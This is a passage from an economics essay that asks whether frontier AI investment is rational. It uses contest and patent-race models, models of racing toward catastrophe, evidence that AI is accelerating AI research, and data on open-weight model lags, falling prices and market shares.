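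An investor in the stock market sample would have earned roughly the market return despite holding a few spectacular winners. Scherer and colleagues imagined putting $1,000 into each of 110 technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986, and keeping the money in the Nasdaq index before and after holding each stock. By the end of 1995, the $110,000 would have grown to $534,580. Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen made up almost 39% of that, while the 35 companies that dropped off the exchange accounted for 4%. The same money invested only in the Nasdaq index would have grown to $501,908, and the difference was not statistically significant.

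The successful projects behind these figures must differ enormously in value, because failures alone would not concentrate the value this much. Scherer and colleagues cite earlier research on projects at 16 industrial companies, where about 27% succeeded technically, reached the market and earned an adequate return. If every success were worth the same, the top tenth of projects would hold 37% of the value, which is less than in any row of the table.

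One likely reason is that growth compounds. A company whose value doubles twice gains 300%, while one whose value halves twice loses only 75%. The share prices in the sample moved almost at random from month to month, and a long run of random percentage changes produces a few very large companies and many small ones.

Skew on this scale also makes spreading money across many projects less effective at reducing risk. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) concluded that even a large number of projects leaves substantial risk. In most of the samples, the number of cases at the top end fell so slowly as value increased that, if the pattern continued without limit, the average would never stabilize as the portfolio grew. The log-normal distribution, which fitted most of the full samples best, does have a stable average, but it can take a great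 many projects to get close to it. An AI company has a few very large projects, which probably tend to succeed or fail together.

The same pattern may apply to the AI prize. A $10 trillion prize could be the expected value of a 90% chance of $1 trillion and a 10% chance of $91 trillion. A firm with a 5% success probability and a 20% win share would then get 91% of its expected winnings from a one-in-a-thousand outcome. Its calculation would depend almost entirely on a case for which it has almost no evidence.

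### Paying for insurance against a singularity

A small probability of a payoff can also support a high price if the payoff would come when investors need the money more. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI stocks as insurance against a singularity, meaning a sudden jump in AI productivity that makes the economy richer and the typical household poorer. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper to Chen's specification, and Chen wrote the preface.

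In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI stocks rise to 3.2 times their old level, and those from other stocks to 1.2 times. Because the household dislikes risk, an extra dollar is worth just over three times as much to it after this loss as before. AI stocks therefore pay the most when the household values money most. With a 1% chance of a singularity each year and no risk of extinction, AI stocks sell for 26.5 times their dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other stocks.

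Varying how much share the household loses separates the demand for insurance from the size of the payoff. The first row below is Chen's result, and the other two come from solving the same equations with a smaller loss.

| Household consumption after a singularity | AI stocks, price/dividend | Other stocks, price/dividend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| Stays the same | 11.8 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
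| Rises by 50% | 9.1 | 8.8 | 1.04 |

If consumption stays the same, the household has nothing to insure against, and AI stocks cost more only because their dividends grow more. Dividend growth accounts for about a fifth of the premium, and hedging accounts for the rest. In the last row, the household keeps its full share of a richer economy, so an extra dollar is worth less to it than before and the premium almost disappears. Chen notes that something like this would happen if households could buy the founders' stakes and other private holdings that they can't buy now.

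The 1% chance applies every year, so it adds up to almost 10% over a decade and 26% over thirty years. At 0.1% a year, the premium is small, with AI stocks selling for 10.4 times their dividends and others for 9.8. A risk of extinction also lowers the premium, since no one collects dividends afterward. If a fifth of singularities were fatal, the ratio of AI stocks' valuation to that of other stocks at 1% a year would drop from 2.0 to 1.7.

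These results are calculated from chosen inputs. Chen compares them with the Nasdaq's rise relative to the broader market, but calls the match only suggestive. Faster earnings growth could explain part of that rise. If investors do buy AI stocks as insurance, though, share prices can be high, and AI companies can raise money cheaply by selling shares, even when few of their shareholders think a singularity is likely.

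### Gamblers and increasing returns

An investor can accept a lottery-like payoff without having a taste for gambling, which is a willingness to pay more than a bet is worth on average for the thrill of a long shot. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average, takes a skewed bet if its expected value is positive and refuses it otherwise. The household in Chen's model pays so much for AI stocks because it dislikes risk.

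Such a payoff also does not imply increasing returns to a firm's own spending, where each dollar adds more to the win share than the one before. In the earlier example, the first $100 billion bought an 18% win share, and the next $50 billion added only two percentage points. If the chance of success is 5%, that firm still has a 1% chance of gaining about $9.9 trillion and a 99% chance of losing $90 billion.

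The two are easy to confuse because economies of scale help create winner-take-all markets. *Digital Innovation and the Distribution of Income* traces such markets to software's ability to be used by any number of people at once, which lets a single product serve everybody at little extra cost. These returns to serving more customers make the prize larger, but the spending that determines who wins it can still have diminishing returns.

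## How rivals change what it pays to spend

The worked example assumed that $150 billion buys a firm a 20% chance of winning, but the price of that chance depends on what the other firms spend. If all five contenders double their budgets, each pays twice as much for the same 20% chance. Economists call this a *contest*, a game in which rivals spend money to win a prize and the losers don't get their money back. Models of contests differ mainly in how spending affects the chance of winning, and that choice largely determines how much the rivals spend in total relative to the value of the prize.

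### Patent races

The earliest models that bear on AI were about patents. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms competing to make the same invention. Each firm makes a single payment at the start, which buys it a constant rate of success per year. A larger payment buys a higher rate, with diminishing returns beyond some point. The first firm to succeed gets the whole prize.

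Suppose one firm succeeds at a rate of 10% a year and its only rival at 5%. The first firm wins two races in three, because it has two thirds of the combined rate. The chance that either firm succeeds within five years is 53%, so the first firm's chance of winning by then is about 35%. Spending more therefore raises a firm's share of wins and also makes the invention likely to come sooner, whoever wins. The break-even formula includes only the first effect, because it takes the success probability as given.

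Loury found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, since its chance of finishing first is lower. The invention still tends to arrive sooner, because more firms are trying. Each firm also spends more than would be best for the group, since it ignores how its progress lowers everyone else's chances.

How much profit remains as rivals enter depends on returns to scale. If returns diminish from the first dollar, every firm expects some profit, though it approaches zero as the number of firms grows without limit. If small research programs have increasing returns, a limited number of firms enter and compete away all the profit. The second case is probably closer to frontier AI, where a small budget buys almost no chance of leading.

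Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society. Firms may do research too fast and choose projects that carry too little risk. They added that a monopolist sometimes gains by reaching an invention before potential competitors, which allows the monopoly to persist. Alphabet and Microsoft are in roughly that position, since a rival's breakthrough could damage their large existing businesses.

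### Shares in proportion to spending

Gordon Tullock's 1980 model of rent seeking, the effort people put into winning favors such as monopoly rights, gives a simple figure for total spending. In the basic version, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent, so a firm that accounts for a fifth of the spending has a 20% chance.

Call one firm's spending *x* and its rivals' combined spending *X*. With success probability *p* and prize *W*, the firm's expected profit is:

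*pW* × *x* / (*x* + *X*) − *x*

One more dollar raises its win share by *X* / (*x* + *X*)². The firm should keep spending until that dollar brings in exactly a dollar of expected prize:

*pW* × *X* / (*x* + *X*)² = 1

If there are *n* identical firms, then *X* is (*n* − 1)*x* and total spending is *nx*. Substituting these into the condition gives each firm's spending:

*x* = *pW*(*n* − 1) / *n*²

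If five firms compete for a $10 trillion prize and the probability of success is 10%, the expected prize is $1 trillion. Each firm spends $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion. Each firm's one-in-five chance at the prize is worth $200 billion on average, so it expects to gain $40 billion after subtracting what it spends.

Spending here means money the firm won't get back. A firm that recovers 40% of its outlay would lose $160 billion on an outlay of about $267 billion. These figures are totals for the whole race, and a firm might spread them over several years.

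The next table changes the number of firms and keeps the expected prize at $1 trillion.

| Firms | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | $111 billion |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion | $40 billion |
| 10 | $90 billion | $900 billion | $10 billion |

*Rent dissipation* is the share of the prize's value that contestants spend trying to win it. It is 50% with two firms, 80% with five and 90% with ten. A small chance of a huge prize can still justify the spending, since every firm in the table expects a profit. But with five firms, each one's expected profit from a $10 trillion prize at 10% odds is only $40 billion.

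Competition also narrows the gap between the break-even probability for the whole outlay and the one for the last dollar. In the five-firm contest, the last dollar breaks even at 10%, because each firm has spent up to that point, and the whole $160 billion breaks even at 8%. With two firms, the last dollar still breaks even at 10%, but the whole outlay breaks even at 5%. An observer who knew the prize and trusted the model could therefore use a firm's spending to estimate the probability of success, rather than only a minimum for it. The firm in the worked example stood to lose $90 billion and broke even at 4.5%. In a five-firm Tullock contest for the same $10 trillion prize, that spending would imply a success probability of 5.6%.

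The observer can't infer the success probability from spending without knowing the prize. A success probability of 5% with a prize of $20 trillion also gives an expected prize of $1 trillion, as does 1% with $100 trillion, so each firm would spend the same $160 billion. Even someone who had seen every budget and understood the contest perfectly would learn only the product of the probability and the prize.

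The equations and the $160 billion figure stay the same if firms divide the market in proportion to their spending instead of one firm winning it all. A firm that cares only about its average payoff values a 20% chance of winning a $10 trillion market the same as a guaranteed 20% share of it.

### Does a rival's spending call for more?

Patel told Amodei that it would be worth buying a trillion dollars of computing power if a competitor was doing the same. In Tullock's contest that is often wrong. Solving the condition above for *x* gives the best budget for a firm that knows what its rivals will spend:

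*x* = √(*pWX*) − *X*

With an expected prize of $1 trillion, the firm should spend $216 billion if its rivals spend $100 billion between them, and $250 billion if they spend $250 billion. If they spend more than that, its best budget falls, to $160 billion against $640 billion and to nothing against $1 trillion. Heavy spending by rivals makes each percentage point of win share more expensive, until it is no longer worth buying.

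Patel's point holds better if a small lead is enough to win. A more general version of Tullock's formula raises each budget to some power before calculating the shares. A firm that outspends its only rival two to one has a 67% chance of winning at a power of 1 and an 89% chance at a power of 3, and is almost certain to win at a power of 10. The power also affects how much firms spend. At a power of one half, each of the five firms would spend $80 billion instead of $160 billion, given the same beliefs and prize. So to infer anything about probability from a budget, an observer needs to know how decisive spending is as well as how big the prize is.

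### When the biggest budget wins

As the power grows without limit, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out how people should bid when each bids once, without seeing the other bids, and everyone knows what the prize is worth to each bidder.

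No predictable budget works in this auction. If a firm were known to spend $300 billion, a rival could spend slightly more and take the prize. If the rival were known to do that, the first firm would do better to spend nothing. Each firm must therefore choose its budget at random, with probabilities that rivals can't exploit.

Baye and colleagues proved that when the prize is worth the same to all the strongest bidders, total bids equal the value of the prize on average and every bidder expects to gain zero. If the expected prize is $1 trillion, two firms would each pick a random budget between zero and $1 trillion, with every amount equally likely. In the equilibrium where five firms all use the same strategy, the average budget is $200 billion, but half the time a firm spends less than $62.5 billion. In other equilibria, some of the five firms spend nothing, and total spending still averages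 $1 trillion.

This makes it hard to infer firms' beliefs from their budgets. Five firms with identical beliefs and prospects would publish very different spending plans.

Suppose two firms compete for a $10 trillion prize but disagree about the chance of transformative AI. The optimist thinks it is 10%, so the prize is worth $1 trillion to it, and the doubter thinks it is 5%, so the prize is worth $500 billion. The doubter will never spend more than $500 billion, so the optimist doesn't need to either. Under the formulas in Baye and colleagues, the optimist picks a budget between zero and $500 billion and spends $250 billion on average. The doubter stays out half the time and spends $125 billion on average.

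If the optimist raises its estimate sixfold, to 60%, its own spending doesn't change. It still bids between zero and $500 billion, because that is still enough to beat the doubter. The doubter, facing a rival with far more to gain, now stays out 92% of the time. The optimist's budget depends on what the prize is worth to the doubter, so an observer couldn't detect the optimist's greater confidence from its budget.

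That result is the strongest theoretical support for the claim that heavy spending is weak evidence of belief, but it depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the largest budget always wins, whereas a real company can outspend everyone and still build a worse model. It also assumes that firms know each other's estimates and commit to their spending once, in secret, whereas technology companies announce their spending plans every quarter and revise them after seeing everyone else's.

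Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled the race for AGI as an all-pay contest and concluded that only the most competitive teams would take part, so the field would stay small. They also found that a prize awarded before anyone reaches AGI would increase research spending and make AGI more likely to arrive. Revenue from today's AI services might act as such a prize. If it does, a firm has a reason to spend more regardless of how likely it thinks AGI is.

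### Repeated rounds and overbidding

AI companies compete through a series of models, and the lead can change within months. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied two-player contests decided over many rounds. An early win often leads both players to spend less, because the one behind sees little hope and cuts back, which lets the leader cut back too. In a series like best-of-seven, or a tug-of-war that ends when one side gets far enough ahead, total spending stays below the value of the prize and doesn't approach it however long the contest is.

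They traced this to contests in which the order of past wins doesn't matter, so a player who wins early can build a lasting advantage. If a player must instead win several rounds in a row, a single loss wipes out the lead. As the required streak gets longer, total spending gets arbitrarily close to the full value of the prize. Deng and colleagues found that this happens when leads are always easy to reverse and the leader still has good reason to keep competing.

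For AI, the prediction depends on whether being ahead helps a company stay ahead. If a better model helps a company build the next one, its rivals should eventually get discouraged and spend less. If competitors can catch up within months, they all have a reason to keep spending, and together they spend nearly as much as the prize is worth. Several companies are still raising their budgets, which fits the second case better but would also fit growing demand from customers.

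In all of these models, firms on average spend no more than the expected prize. In laboratory experiments, however, people's bids in all-pay auctions often add up to more than the prize is worth, and people in Tullock contests tend to spend more than the theory predicts. Possible reasons include simple errors and the pleasure of winning.

Suppose, for illustration, that the five firms overspent by half. Each would spend $240 billion instead of $160 billion and would expect to lose $40 billion. An observer who assumed they had calculated correctly would put their success probability at 15% when it was 10%. Students bidding for small sums are too unlike a board of directors with a finance department for the experiments to show how much, if at all, AI companies overspend. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that competitors will stop spending once it is no longer profitable.

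### Spending to avoid a loss

In the analysis so far, a firm that loses the race loses only what it spent, but it may also lose part of its existing business. For example, Google would sell fewer search advertisements if another company's AI answered everyone's questions. This *defensive loss*, *L*, happens only if transformative AI arrives and a rival wins.

If transformative AI arrives, a firm with win share *q* gains *W* with probability *q* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *q*. Its expected profit is:

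*p*[*qW* − (1 − *q*)*L*] − *x*

This can be rearranged as:

*pq*(*W* + *L*) − *pL* − *x*

The firm can't change the middle term, so it should behave as if it were competing for a prize of *W* + *L*. In the worked example, adding a defensive loss of $5 trillion to the $10 trillion prize lowers the break-even probability from 4.5% to 3%.

The threat of loss can leave a firm's spending unchanged and still make the firm worse off. Suppose the prize and the defensive loss are $5 trillion each. The effective prize is $10 trillion, so with five firms and a 10% success probability, each firm again spends $160 billion. If transformative AI arrives, each firm has a 20% chance of gaining $5 trillion and an 80% chance of losing $5 trillion, for an average loss of $3 trillion. Given the 10% chance of arrival, the expected loss is $300 billion. Including the $160 billion it spends, each firm expects to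 be $460 billion worse off than if there were no race.

Staying out would be worse, because a rival would then be certain to win if transformative AI arrived, and the firm would expect to lose $500 billion. Spending $160 billion leaves the firm $40 billion better off on average than staying out, even after subtracting the amount spent.

This is close to what Zuckerberg described when he said that a company that fell behind would be "out of position". It also explains how a firm can be right that underinvesting is riskier than overinvesting and still expect the whole contest to leave it poorer. The argument is weaker for a start-up, which has little existing business to lose. A giant can lose a great deal, but its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, and no similar limit applies to the prize.

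### Rational for whom

For a single firm, "rational" means only that no other budget would do better, given what its rivals are spending. Each of the five firms in the last example is rational in this sense, but together they expect to lose $2.3 trillion.

Most of that loss would occur even if they stopped spending, as long as someone else still built transformative AI. They could avoid only the $800 billion they spend. If all five halved their budgets, their win shares wouldn't change and together they would save $400 billion.

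Such an agreement would be hard to keep. If four firms each spent $80 billion, the best budget for the fifth would be $246 billion, which would raise its win share from 20% to 43% and leave it $69 billion better off than keeping the agreement. The other firms know this and have the same incentive.

A shareholder who owns equal stakes in all five companies doesn't care which of them wins. If there is no defensive loss, the five will share an expected prize of $1 trillion whatever they spend, and they spend $800 billion of it competing over which company gets it. She would prefer them to spend as little as possible. With the defensive loss she is worse off, because the winner would gain $5 trillion and the other four would lose a combined $20 trillion. Many investors are in a similar position because they hold all of these companies through index funds.

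If spending made transformative AI more likely or brought it forward, as it does in Loury's patent race, she would want some of it, though still less than the firms choose on their own. She would also view data centers differently when revenue from ordinary customers covers their costs, because the only wasted spending is the part that merely changes which company wins the prize.

The chief executive of one company has no reason to share her view, because his board judges him on that company's results. An outsider who concludes from the budgets that the industry must expect to profit from AI is assuming that the firms act as a group. Anyone who infers beliefs from investment, as Wachter and Wachter do, has to consider how much of that investment comes from this kind of rivalry.

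### Racing toward a catastrophe

The defensive loss becomes extreme if losing means that a rival controls superintelligence, or that the technology destroys everyone. In Tan's model, two states each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy pays the deployment cost and gets most of the value. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same disaster, so the disaster cancels out of the decision.

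Suppose deployment costs $150 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $5 trillion. A safe system is worth $1 trillion to the first player to deploy and nothing to the second. A player who deploys first has an 80% chance of gaining $1 trillion and a 20% chance of losing $5 trillion, and pays the $150 billion in either case, for an expected loss of $350 billion. If it waits and the other player deploys, it gains nothing and still faces the same 20% chance of catastrophe, for an expected loss of $1 trillion, so it chooses to deploy.

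With no rival, the player would wait until a safe system was worth at least $1.44 trillion. With a rival, it deploys once the value passes $187.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", where a player deploys even though it expects to lose by it. If the catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion instead, the upper figure rises to $2.69 trillion and the lower one doesn't change. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't slow the race, but it widens the range of values at which players race at an expected loss.

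A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, deploying first is worth an extra $500 billion to it, because that lowers the chance of the $5 trillion loss from 30% to 20%. In this case the size of the catastrophe does matter, and a larger one speeds up the race.

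The cancellation doesn't require a single winner, because the catastrophe is the same for both players however they divide the value. But the suicide region does depend on the division. If the second player gets a quarter of the value, the lower figure doubles to $375 billion. The region disappears when the second player's share reaches about 46.5%, and at half nobody gains by going first. In this example, the second player would need nearly an equal share before the race became safe.

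In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that both earn profits throughout the race, and reached a less fatalistic conclusion. Each firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends if both firms stop. When the danger is low, each firm prefers to continue whatever the other does, but when it is high, each prefers to stop if the other does.

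If the firms can see each other stop, they don't race past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and want to stop too. If they are slow to find out, both may race until there is a disaster, and the same can happen if each suspects that the other would never stop. Similarly, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favor a slowdown if every competitor joined in, but Amodei added that it would be very hard to enforce.

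The two models give different results because restraint has a different effect in each. In Tan's model, a player who waits lets the other one deploy, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, stopping can persuade the rival to stop, so the size of the danger matters again. Fudenberg and Koh don't assume a single winner, but their firms still race too far when they can't observe or trust each other.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

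In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the contest from other reasons for going fast. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

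Every lab that survives has a business, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much as its business. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance.

Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the cumulative danger before a lab accepted it. The answer for a racing lab is 8.3 percentage points, which has three parts:

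- 0.25 points because the lab would rather have its money sooner
- 0.5 points because its rivals bear two thirds of the harm from the danger it creates
- 7.5 points because a month's delay would hurt its chance of winning the prize.

If the same rule applied to all three labs, only the first part would remain, because no lab would fall behind. The table shows the result in each case.

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
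|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If the labs first had to bear all the harm from the danger they create, removing the contest would close only the remaining 39%. Averaging the two figures, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk. When Gan ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, that average fell to 44%.

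A more basic problem is that Gan assumed the 50% research share, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose it. The other two motives were too weak to explain such a fast race, so the contest had to account for the rest. The exercise shows how strong the competitive motive would have to be if labs behaved this way, not how strong it is. The fit also determines only the product of how decisive speed is and how large the prize is, so it can't distinguish a modest prize in a race where speed matters a lot from a large prize in one where speed matters less.

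In this model, adding rivals makes each lab race harder, whereas in Tullock's and Loury's models it makes each firm spend less. This is partly because Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. With more labs, each is responsible for a smaller share of the danger and has less reason to be careful. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the competitive motive is strongest with three labs and weakens as more join.

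One lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

The model can't explain why capital spending has grown so much, because in it, computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. The labs choose only how to use it. Even with a single winner, they race only if the prize is large compared with what the losers keep and going faster improves their odds of getting it. If speed doesn't improve the odds, a lottery still picks a single winner, but the race almost stops. If speed matters as much as before but the prize falls from half of the industry's value to a quarter, the labs' research share drops from 50% to about 8%.

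## Would one firm win, and would it keep the gains?

A firm can collect a $10 trillion prize only if its lead in AI lasts and its customers have no good alternative. Neither condition holds today, since several companies sell models of similar quality and prices are falling quickly. One firm could still end up far ahead, mainly because AI now speeds up AI research, so a company with better models might use them to improve faster than its competitors.

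### AI that speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

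*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates how much AI must be helping the researchers. Cotra explains that models improve through bigger training runs and better algorithms. AI mainly speeds up improvement in the algorithms, so they must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery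 rises with the square root of labor, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to about ten, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

If that help keeps growing as the models improve, progress could become extremely fast. But a firm needs a lead to win a winner-take-all prize, and speed alone doesn't create one. Suppose a rival is three months behind and both firms double their pace. The rival is still behind by the same amount of progress, but now needs only six weeks to cover it. The leader pulls away only if it speeds up more than its rival. Over a year, a leader moving at twice the old pace makes 24 months' worth of old-pace progress, while a rival moving at one and a half times the old pace makes 18.

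METR's study covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether the company is pulling away from OpenAI or Google. Under Cotra's square-root formula, a richer rival whose AI provides half as much research labor could match the leader by using twice as much computing power for experiments.

Rivals can also copy a leading firm's methods. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid giving other developers confidential details that might speed them up. The company evidently thinks rivals could use its methods, so part of its lead depends on keeping them secret. Patel told Amodei that very few technologies seem to spread as fast as progress in AI algorithms. Amodei granted that if AI models learn to build AI models, that ability could spread through the whole economy until nobody has a lasting advantage in anything. He expects this only long after AI reaches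 the level of his "country of geniuses". Automated research could therefore create or destroy a monopoly, depending on how quickly others acquire it.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's stock market filing, describes Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. That expectation gives a firm reason to spend heavily even if it thinks its rivals will manage it too.

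### Fixed costs, users and private models

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, which favors firms with many customers. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example in which a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. A rival with an equally good model and a quarter of the customers would take in $1 billion but spend $1 billion on training and $250 million running the model, for a loss of $250 million.

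Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found that developers of large language models competed fiercely, but warned that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market later. They worried that the market might tip toward one firm, and that companies might gain power by owning several stages of production, such as a model and the cloud it runs on.

Fixed costs limit the number of firms but don't reduce it to one. If the market in Amodei's example doubled, the small rival would make $500 million. The market supports fewer firms if training costs grow faster than revenue. In the same example, the next model costs $10 billion.

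Feedback from users could do more to produce a single winner. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on such feedback as an area where labs with closed models could dominate. More users would then produce a better model, which would attract more users. Amodei told Patel that monopolies such as Facebook's ordinarily come from network effects, where each user makes a product more valuable to the others. Learning from users would bring AI closer to having such effects.

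A leader might also keep its best models for itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, and run their models with vastly more computing power than customers can. Rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. But a private model brings in no revenue, and Amodei said that a firm without revenue couldn't raise money or buy more computing power the next year. A lab can hold back its newest model while it sells the previous one, but it can't stop selling altogether unless someone else funds it.

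### How far behind the rivals are

The most visible competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight release with the first publicly available proprietary model that had scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. It scored 337, while the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

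Earlier open-weight flagships trailed the proprietary leaders by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3). Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December. These lags aren't getting steadily longer, as they should be if the proprietary leaders were pulling away from everyone else. Raschka notes, though, that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

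Most other comparisons find longer lags. Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability, while Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can finish. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with published questions from tests with secret ones.

| Measure | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
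|---|---|---|
| Progress index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | Raschka | 64 days |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Tests with public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Tests with private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how well a model will work for customers. Even so, a lag of eight to ten months is short for an investment that has to pay off over many years.

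How much the lag matters depends on the task. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reports that open and closed models can both handle tasks under eight hours, and that in September the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader. Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. On that account, the leader has something to sell as long as harder tasks remain, but it can't charge much for the tasks that were hard last year.

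### Thirteen times cheaper every year

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may be able to charge a premium only briefly, before competition and better technology remove it. A firm that wanted to earn $1 trillion a year indefinitely would have to keep reaching new levels of performance or find another way to keep competitors out.

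Prices can fall without profits falling. If the cost of running a model drops just as fast, the seller's percentage margin stays the same, and customers may buy far more. Some of the decline may also be temporary. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr noted that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the low price is a subsidy. A leader that is both better and cheaper would also be hard to undercut. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, says that frontier developers are themselves getting cheaper at each level of performance, and for that reason considers the threat from open models smaller than it looks.

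### Market shares and switching

Market positions have changed quickly. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would catch up in about a year if it started with a third of its rival's revenue.

Anthropic's growth then slowed. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, or about 4.4-fold a year. Mowshowitz thinks customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, though he also mentions claims that summer is a weak season. METR found that Anthropic's research was going twice as fast as before during this period, but any advantage this gave the company didn't prevent it from losing ground for a quarter.

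Survey evidence on switching is older and comes from Menlo Ventures, which has an interest in the results as an investor in Anthropic. It found in mid-2025 that Anthropic supplied 32% of the language model use that businesses build into their own software, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. OpenAI's share had been half at the end of 2023. Yet only 11% of those surveyed had switched vendors in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor.

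The two findings are compatible in a fast-growing market, where new spending can shift market shares a long way. A company can also buy from several suppliers and move work between them without dropping any, for example by sending routine jobs to a cheap open model and hard ones to the newest closed model. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, argues that loyalty to one vendor has limited appeal when prices fall this fast. The survey suggests that customers are more loyal than Martindale's argument implies, but not loyal enough to protect a leader that falls behind.

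### Several winners

Some of the people doing the spending don't expect a single winner. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won't be just one winner* (Lake, 2025) reports that when Pichai was asked in May 2025 about OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, he said, "I think all of us are going to do well in this scenario". He added that some of the biggest winners might not exist yet, as Google didn't when the internet began. Alphabet was then planning $75 billion of capex for the year, and its guidance for 2026 is more than two and a half times that. Pichai evidently didn't need to believe in a winner-take-all race to approve a very large budget, although he may have had reasons to sound friendly about competitors.

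Amodei, who expects three or four main firms, argued to Patel that they would make money. Entering the industry takes enormous capital and skill, and a new firm would reduce the profits that attracted it. The remaining firms would settle into a *Cournot equilibrium*, in which each firm chooses how much to produce given what the others produce. Profits in such an industry are above zero but not astronomical.

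The simplest textbook version gives a sense of scale. It assumes identical firms, a constant cost per unit and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises. Together, *n* firms then earn this fraction of what a monopolist would earn:

4*n* / (*n* + 1)²

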